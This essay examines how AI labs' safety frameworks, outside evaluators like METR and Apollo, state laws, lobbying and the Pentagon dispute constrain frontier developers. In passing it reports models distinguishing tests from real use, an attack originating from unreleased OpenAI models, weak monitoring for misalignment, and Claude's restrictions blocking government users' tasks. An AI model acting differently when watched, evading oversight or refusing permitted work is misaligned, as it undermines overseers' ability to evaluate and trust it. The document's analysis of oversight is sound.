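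The case for working inside a lab is therefore good for someone who does safety work, can speak publicly and has decided in advance what would make her leave. It is weak for someone who builds more capable models now, hoping to have influence at a critical moment later. The labs are automating their own research, and the closer they come to succeeding, the less they will have to fear losing their researchers.

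## Published safety commitments and who checks them

An employee who wants her company to delay a model usually has to argue for it when the model is nearly finished and everyone can see what the company would lose by waiting. A company that publishes a safety framework tries to settle the argument in advance by writing down which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do when a model has them.

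### How a safety framework works

To address the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a company first sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help to a person with only basic scientific training. It needs a test of whether a model has reached the threshold, perhaps a trial in which novices plan the work with and without the model. It also names the safeguards required above the threshold, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back or stops training it. Someone has to judge the test results, and the policy can be amended by whoever holds that power.

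Companies have acted on this reasoning at least once. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, second *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

But every part can fail. Bengio and colleagues also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a company may learn only how a model behaves when it seems to detect a test. The person judging the results may have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of its seven co-founders and owns shares worth billions of dollars. Finally, a company that can rewrite its policy in the week a model reaches the threshold can undo all the other parts, so its policy is only a prediction of how it will behave.

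### From one evaluator to twelve companies

METR developed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, while it was still the evaluations team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments to publish frameworks too. By the end of 2025, 12 companies had one, including Meta and xAI, and California was about to make such policies compulsory for large developers.

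This proposal came from a small nonprofit and spread through the industry in two years, which is rare. It was easy to accept because each company wrote its own terms.

### Two attempts to score the companies

Also in 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. The companies promised, for example, to let outsiders test their models and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checks each company against them, using only evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

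The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of them, including Meta, scored zero.

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company might guard its models well but keep its methods secret to avoid helping thieves. High scores can also mislead, because a company could earn the point for advancing safety research while giving its safety team far fewer chips than promised, as people at OpenAI say their company did. The scores also can't show whether the White House changed what companies did, since some may have been doing these things already.

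Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve written frameworks against 65 weighted criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

A young industry is likely to score low when judged by the standards of nuclear power. It is fairer to compare each company with what AI companies have already agreed to. The right-hand column below shows the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion.

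| Part of the framework | Median score | Copying the best of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

The gap is widest in governance, where improvement needs no scientific breakthrough. Any company could appoint a senior risk officer or have its internal auditors check its safety work, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" about drastic steps like pausing development, so an outsider can't tell whether they have broken a promise. Several measured risk relative to their competitors. If all of them did that, they could all become more dangerous without breaking their commitments.

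Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's documents may not match its practice, and Anthropic soon disclosed an example. In August 2026 it reported that a safeguard against biological weapons had lapsed for eleven months in contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The lapse ran from May 2025 to April 2026, so the filters were off for these chats when Anthropic's policy came first in the ranking. Nobody could have found the lapse by reading the policy, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it. Contractors are also less likely than the general public to include a would-be terrorist.

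### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, required it to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. But a 2024 version allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same capability threshold without equivalent ones.

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of the policy, which no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about the risk. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires regular risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has kept amending the policy since, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists revised thresholds for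 automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead wouldn't help anyone. Dario Amodei defended the change in October as necessary for flexibility, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. He added that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

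Kaplan's argument is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and gained goodwill and recruits from it. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as a pause became more likely to do so.

A better argument for the change is that a strict rule gives the people who test a model a reason to find that it falls just short of the threshold, because they know that one result could halt the company. A looser rule weakens that incentive. Anthropic has become less reassuring since February. In August it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". The looser rule may explain the increase, but more capable models could explain it just as well.

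Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker document, its "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei again defended this on grounds of flexibility. A company that faces fines for breaking its own policy has a reason to promise less in it. But the attack on Hugging Face came from unreleased OpenAI models, so it is risky to leave internal use without binding rules.

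### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Now that Anthropic's promise to pause is gone, much more depends on whether its risk reports are right. METR has reviewed them since the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). METR has tended to accept Anthropic's conclusions but criticise the reasoning behind them.

In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but it agreed, partly because its own tests had since indicated that the model couldn't do such research.

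In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities rather than the quality of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

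This should worry anyone reassured by the word "low", because safety that depends on a model's limited abilities is temporary, and Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

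METR had much better access for a third review, in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the review for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly one evaluator for every 2,000 Anthropic employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times.

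In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but hid how close that estimate was to two, which METR would have had trouble showing without access to the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk had been low in July, but that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

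The public can't check METR's judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and someone who fears a race should want such details kept secret. But the same reason would also justify redacting almost anything embarrassing about how fast Anthropic is moving, so readers have to trust METR to distinguish legitimate redactions from self-serving ones.

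### Evaluators inside the labs

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also need to see whether a company's monitors cover all its models and how staff respond to a warning.

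METR tried a wider check in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. xAI did not take part.

After Amodei promised in September to let evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can, however, redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and less freedom to publish.

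Altman made the same promise on 12 September, but OpenAI delivered less than he promised. In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The other two, Apollo Research and the nonprofit research lab Transluce, have published the fullest terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

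| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| **What the company can hold back** | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
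| **What the evaluator can reveal** | Whether redactions affected its conclusions | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. It can't demand that Apollo redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

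The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of these terms, because OpenAI's most serious known accident involved such models. Transluce will at least give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. That gives the committee a source of technical advice outside OpenAI's management, which it has lacked.

Critics pointed out that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good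 Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but thought the company was retreating from what Altman had promised. Both views are fair, because six weeks is a sensible length for a trial but too short to replace a long-term evaluator.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to refuse the audit.

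METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments and can afford not to, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its reviews are also not flattering. But a friendly reviewer and an honest one might both conclude that the risk is low and the evidence poor, so the reviews can't show whether METR's ties to Anthropic influence its judgment.

Gyges is right about the evaluators' lack of authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor, and the supervisor's agency can order the bank to change. METR can only publish a complaint, which Anthropic can ignore, and Anthropic can also end the arrangement. The threat of a bad report may be enough to get Anthropic to correct a careless mistake, but probably not to stop a model on which its revenue depends.

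## Public campaigns, lobbying and law

Unlike METR, a regulator could order a lab to change if legislators gave it the power. Since 2024 the safety movement has put much of its effort into passing laws that would grant this power, and into giving labs stronger reasons to be careful in the meantime.

### How outside pressure works

A reputation for safety helps a lab hire. According to Semafor, most of Anthropic's fights with the White House, including one over the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous weapons, improved its standing with the engineers it wants to recruit. Campaigners can threaten to damage that reputation, but the threat only works on companies that have presented themselves as careful. It therefore puts the most pressure on the labs that may need it least, and little on a company like Meta, which has little reputation for safety to lose.

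Investors can ask for conditions before they buy shares. They have the most leverage before a listing, because the founders of Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic can outvote them afterwards.

Law can bind every lab, and it usually starts from something a few of them already do. Once several companies had published safety frameworks, no company could credibly tell legislators that writing one was impossible. A law can then require the remaining companies to write one and penalize any company that ignores its own.

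### SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth-led group that became Encode. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, pay for yearly outside audits and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

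OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that a state law might drive engineers out of California. Its opposition was awkward because Altman had asked the Senate in May 2023 for a federal agency to license powerful models. Musk backed the bill, although it would have covered xAI.

In July 2024 Anthropic declined to support California's SB 1047 unless its author, Scott Wiener, changed it. It wanted him to drop a proposed new agency and to let the state sue only once a company had caused harm or was about to. Wiener accepted much of this, which weakened the bill. In August Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Lansing (2026) therefore oversimplifies in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* by writing that Anthropic publicly opposed the bill.

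Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. That was reasonable in 2024. But suing after the harm is a poor remedy for the disasters the bill covered, because the largest could bankrupt any company or leave no one alive to sue.

The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and said it could give the public a "false sense of security".

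### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom then asked a group of experts what to do instead. One of its leaders was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later became a trustee and then an executive at Anthropic. The group recommended more transparency, and Wiener wrote SB 53 along those lines, without the audits or the duty of reasonable care.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed up to the European Union's code of practice or to testing by the federal government.

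New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that it was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it on the model of SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as rewritten |
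|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duty** | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of disaster | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| **Time to report an incident** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum fine** | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
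| **Status** | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Never took effect | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The fines are tiny compared with the revenue of a company like OpenAI, which at November's rate takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A public lawsuit by the state would probably hurt a lab more than the fine would, particularly if the lab was about to sell shares.

SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. Advocates had wanted a law that could stop a dangerous release, but SB 53 only makes a company's promises public and harder to break in secret.

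### Washington and Anthropic's draft bill

These state laws may not last. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times*, and the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though his order can't repeal them. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all favoured a single federal standard over separate state ones.

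Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices. Safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

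Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the company's draft bill point by point, and Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. They disagreed most about how the government should block a model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to present an independent evaluator's assessment to a federal court and ask it to block the model. Cimino compared this to how the government handles urgent chemical or workplace hazards, and said the power needed safeguards against abuse.

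Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be irreversible, so the government should block first and argue later. He added that an evaluator chosen by the lab might be the government's only source of information from inside the lab. He also pointed out that the government already blocks first, as it did earlier in 2026 when it put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 over fears that users could get round the model's safeguards. He thought it had done so in a damaging, improvised way.

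Anthropic had good reason to fear that the administration would abuse the power to block models, since the two had been in disputes for much of the year. But a company can release a wrongly blocked model a few weeks later, so a mistaken block does less damage than releasing a model that causes irreparable harm. A temporary block with a fast appeal would address both risks better than the draft did.

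Cimino conceded more on other points. He said Anthropic would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut a model down. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the draft's definition of a catastrophe, which came from Californian law. This did not reassure Mowshowitz, because a company's first draft tends to set the terms of the negotiation. A congressman who hears that the "safety lab" would accept a weak bill has little reason to offer a stronger one.

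### Political money

The largest AI fund in the 2026 elections was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It opposes state regulation of AI and raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. They gave their own money, not OpenAI's, but that may not reassure legislators who want to regulate the company.

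Meta had put about $65 million into its own political groups by February 2026. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Opponents of state regulation, including Meta, together had more than nine times as much as Anthropic gave, though Public First Action had other donors too.

Some leaders had paid for access earlier. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration in 2025, as did Meta and Google. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, far more than any other lab leader.

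Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Attacking one sponsor also warns other legislators who are considering similar bills. Outsiders can't count the bills that legislators decide not to introduce as a result, so the group's spending probably has a larger effect than the record of votes shows.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, most of which had criticised its restructuring. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to Nathan Calvin of Encode at his home in August 2025, while Encode was campaigning for SB 53. OpenAI asked for his messages about that bill and any dealings with Musk. It also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a small watchdog group.

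OpenAI's Jason Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was coordinating them. Encode and The Midas Project both said Musk didn't fund them.

Kwon's explanation justifies some questions to Encode, since a party to a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent paid for a supporting brief. It doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill unrelated to the case. Relative to their budgets, a group of a few people also pays far more to answer a subpoena than OpenAI pays to send one. Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI official who later testified that Altman had been honest with him, wrote at the time that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

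The subpoenas did not stop the critics. SB 53 became law, and the attorneys general still imposed conditions on the restructuring. Calvin's account also gave OpenAI several weeks of bad publicity.

### What state officials asked of the labs before they listed

Public officials who look after pension money tried to use the companies' stock market listings to put pressure on them. On 12 May 2026 ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's filings carefully, because of reported overlaps between Altman's investments and OpenAI's business partners. In June, the day before SpaceX listed, a coalition of 13 state financial officers urged it to give shareholders more rights, according to the Maryland Comptroller's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026).

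In October New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to pause its listing until it had dealt with concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development (Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). Anthropic contacted him within days (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO*, 2026), but went ahead with the listing five weeks later.

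Officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico then wrote to Amodei and the board. According to Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026), they asked Anthropic to explain how it will manage the existential risks it warns about, set an end date for the founders' special votes, and reveal more about how the Long-Term Benefit Trust works. They also asked it to publish reports on how delaying a model would affect the company's revenue, cash and debts.

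The last request is the cleverest, because publishing those figures would give investors less reason to panic when Anthropic delayed a model and would let outsiders see how much it had given up by waiting.

The officials had little to bargain with, however, because an investor who has to buy can't threaten to stay away. In their letter about OpenAI, the attorneys general wrote that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" because many of them hold funds that buy whatever large companies are on the market, according to Bloomberg Tax's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

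### The "MisAnthropic" statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic listed, campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The three-sentence statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its safety image to win over investors, staff and the public. It also says the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suit it. It ends by calling on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

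The Center for AI Safety announced that it had "joined" the coalition, but later acknowledged in its newsletter that it led the coalition (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #86*). In 2023, it had collected Amodei's signature on the extinction statement. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

About 430 people had signed by the evening of the listing, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, and more than 1,000 had signed by 24 November. They included Nate Soares, president of MIRI; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and the economist Oliver Hart, co-author of the theory of amoral drift. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Hendrycks as saying that coalition members "disagree on almost everything".

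This wide range of signatories made the statement newsworthy but kept it from including any specific demand. Verdon and the leaders of PauseAI all signed, but they could not have agreed on what Anthropic should do next. About a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters the following day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Jacob Coxon spoke to them.

The first charge is accurate, since Anthropic says both things in its prospectus. "Quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published its new policy and Jared Kaplan defended it in *Time*. Anthropic answered its critics that month in general terms, saying it has tried to start a race to the top on safety, but this doesn't address the first charge. Amodei's argument against stopping unilaterally does address it, but the founders of all three labs used the same argument to justify starting their labs.

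### Why some allies broke with Anthropic and others didn't

Nolan reports that prominent safety figures who had once sympathised with Anthropic now see it as a threat. In 2026 the company had dropped its promise to pause, told investors that self-improving AI was central to its plans, and circulated the draft bill. Many advocates had accepted a fast, careful lab on the understanding that it would stop when things became dangerous and would push for strong laws in the meantime, but by November they doubted it would do either.

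They also had a tactical reason to single out Anthropic. Politicians might mistake Anthropic's views, unlike Meta's, for those of the movement, and then assume that the movement accepts the company's compromises.

Other critics had never been allies. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic's policies always focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing chatbots, such as errors and fraud. In her view, the 2026 changes only removed a "veneer of safety".

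Many safety researchers stayed on good terms with Anthropic or, like Evan Hubinger, kept working there. The best argument on their side is that the campaign could create bad incentives. Anthropic opposed the ban on state laws, endorsed SB 53, funded candidates who support regulation and gave METR access. If the lab that did these things gets the worst publicity, other labs may conclude that it is safer to promise nothing. And if the campaign damaged only Anthropic, its customers and researchers would mostly go to OpenAI, Google or xAI, which are building the same technology.

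Nobody from METR or Apollo Research is among the names displayed on the statement's website. This is weak evidence of what their staff think, because evaluators who need a lab's cooperation can't easily sign a petition against it.

Both sides have a point, and a campaign could satisfy both by criticising particular decisions, which managers can fix, instead of judging the whole company. The backlash against the draft bill did this, and Anthropic promised changes within days.

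### Whether the labs want rules that shut out rivals

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic supports start-ups, as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported. He also said the company had backed an exemption for them.

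The bills' thresholds support Amodei. A law can protect big companies from small ones only if it burdens the small ones, and most start-ups will never come near these thresholds. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the main duties in SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The labs' lobbying doesn't fit the accusation either. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which they would have supported if they had wanted to use it against competitors. Sacks's best example is Altman's 2023 licensing proposal, since licences are a classic barrier to newcomers, but by May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring companies to get approval before a release would be "disastrous".

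The subtler charge, that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 to gain an advantage over competitors, is harder to dismiss. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required almost no change from it and made less careful competitors catch up. But the endorsement is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a company would have endorsed the bill whether it only wanted an advantage over xAI or sincerely wanted every lab to be more careful.

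The Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint. The record supports the Center's complaint better. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047, criticised the stronger version of the RAISE Act and drafted a federal bill that would have overridden some state laws. OpenAI and Meta did more to resist regulation but, unlike Anthropic, hadn't built their reputations on supporting it.

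Anthropic has not yet backed a bill that would impose an expensive requirement it doesn't already meet. It may soon have the chance to back one. According to Eastmoney, the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who also demanded answers from Anthropic before its listing, is likely to chair the Senate Banking Committee from January.

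## The leaders compared: what each has said and what each has done

Lobbying is a poor guide to a leader's values, because someone who works to weaken a bill may sincerely think the bill is bad. A better comparison came in early 2026, when the Pentagon asked several labs to accept much the same terms. By the end of April, Anthropic had refused, while xAI, OpenAI and Google had agreed.

### The Pentagon's demand

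Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its contract barred using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

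Amodei refused two days later, and gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to control them.

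On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stops military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Hours later Altman announced that OpenAI had its own deal for classified work.

Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Altman had just told his staff he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that he also told them the government was willing to name those lines in the contract. The wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is weaker than those statements suggest. It allows use for "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Amodei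 pointed out to his own staff that Hegseth could change that policy himself. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. But the only dated weapons policy in the published wording is a directive cited for its rules on testing.

OpenAI's other safeguards don't depend on the deal's wording. Its models run only in the cloud and not on drones, it controls their safety filters, and its own cleared engineers work alongside the military. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes a memo to staff in which Amodei replied that such measures were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model can't determine whether a human will approve a strike or where the data it analyses came from, and that users can lie to it.

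After a backlash from its employees, OpenAI amended the deal on 2 March. The new terms prohibit "deliberate" tracking of Americans, including with purchased data, and exclude intelligence agencies such as the NSA. Lawyers objected that "deliberate" leaves room for surveillance that the government calls incidental.

The amendment is odd given Amodei's memo. He wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". If he is right, the Pentagon agreed to a limit on purchased data with OpenAI within days of refusing one to Anthropic. The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's limit because its wording was looser, or it may by then have objected mainly to Anthropic itself.

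The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. In August federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance", according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users asked for. Anthropic has requested a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant it.

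### Sam Altman

Altman has been fairly consistent about the danger of AI but not about what governments should do. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, and OpenAI proposed an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. The same month he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before a release would be disastrous. In July 2026 he returned to the nuclear precedent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his plan for a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

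His position has tended to follow the politics. He asked for licences when ChatGPT had alarmed Congress, opposed them when a new administration wanted less regulation, and called for certification once the government was worried again. His main argument in 2025 was the need to stay ahead of China, but China was already a competitor when he proposed licences. He may still have changed his mind for good reasons each time.

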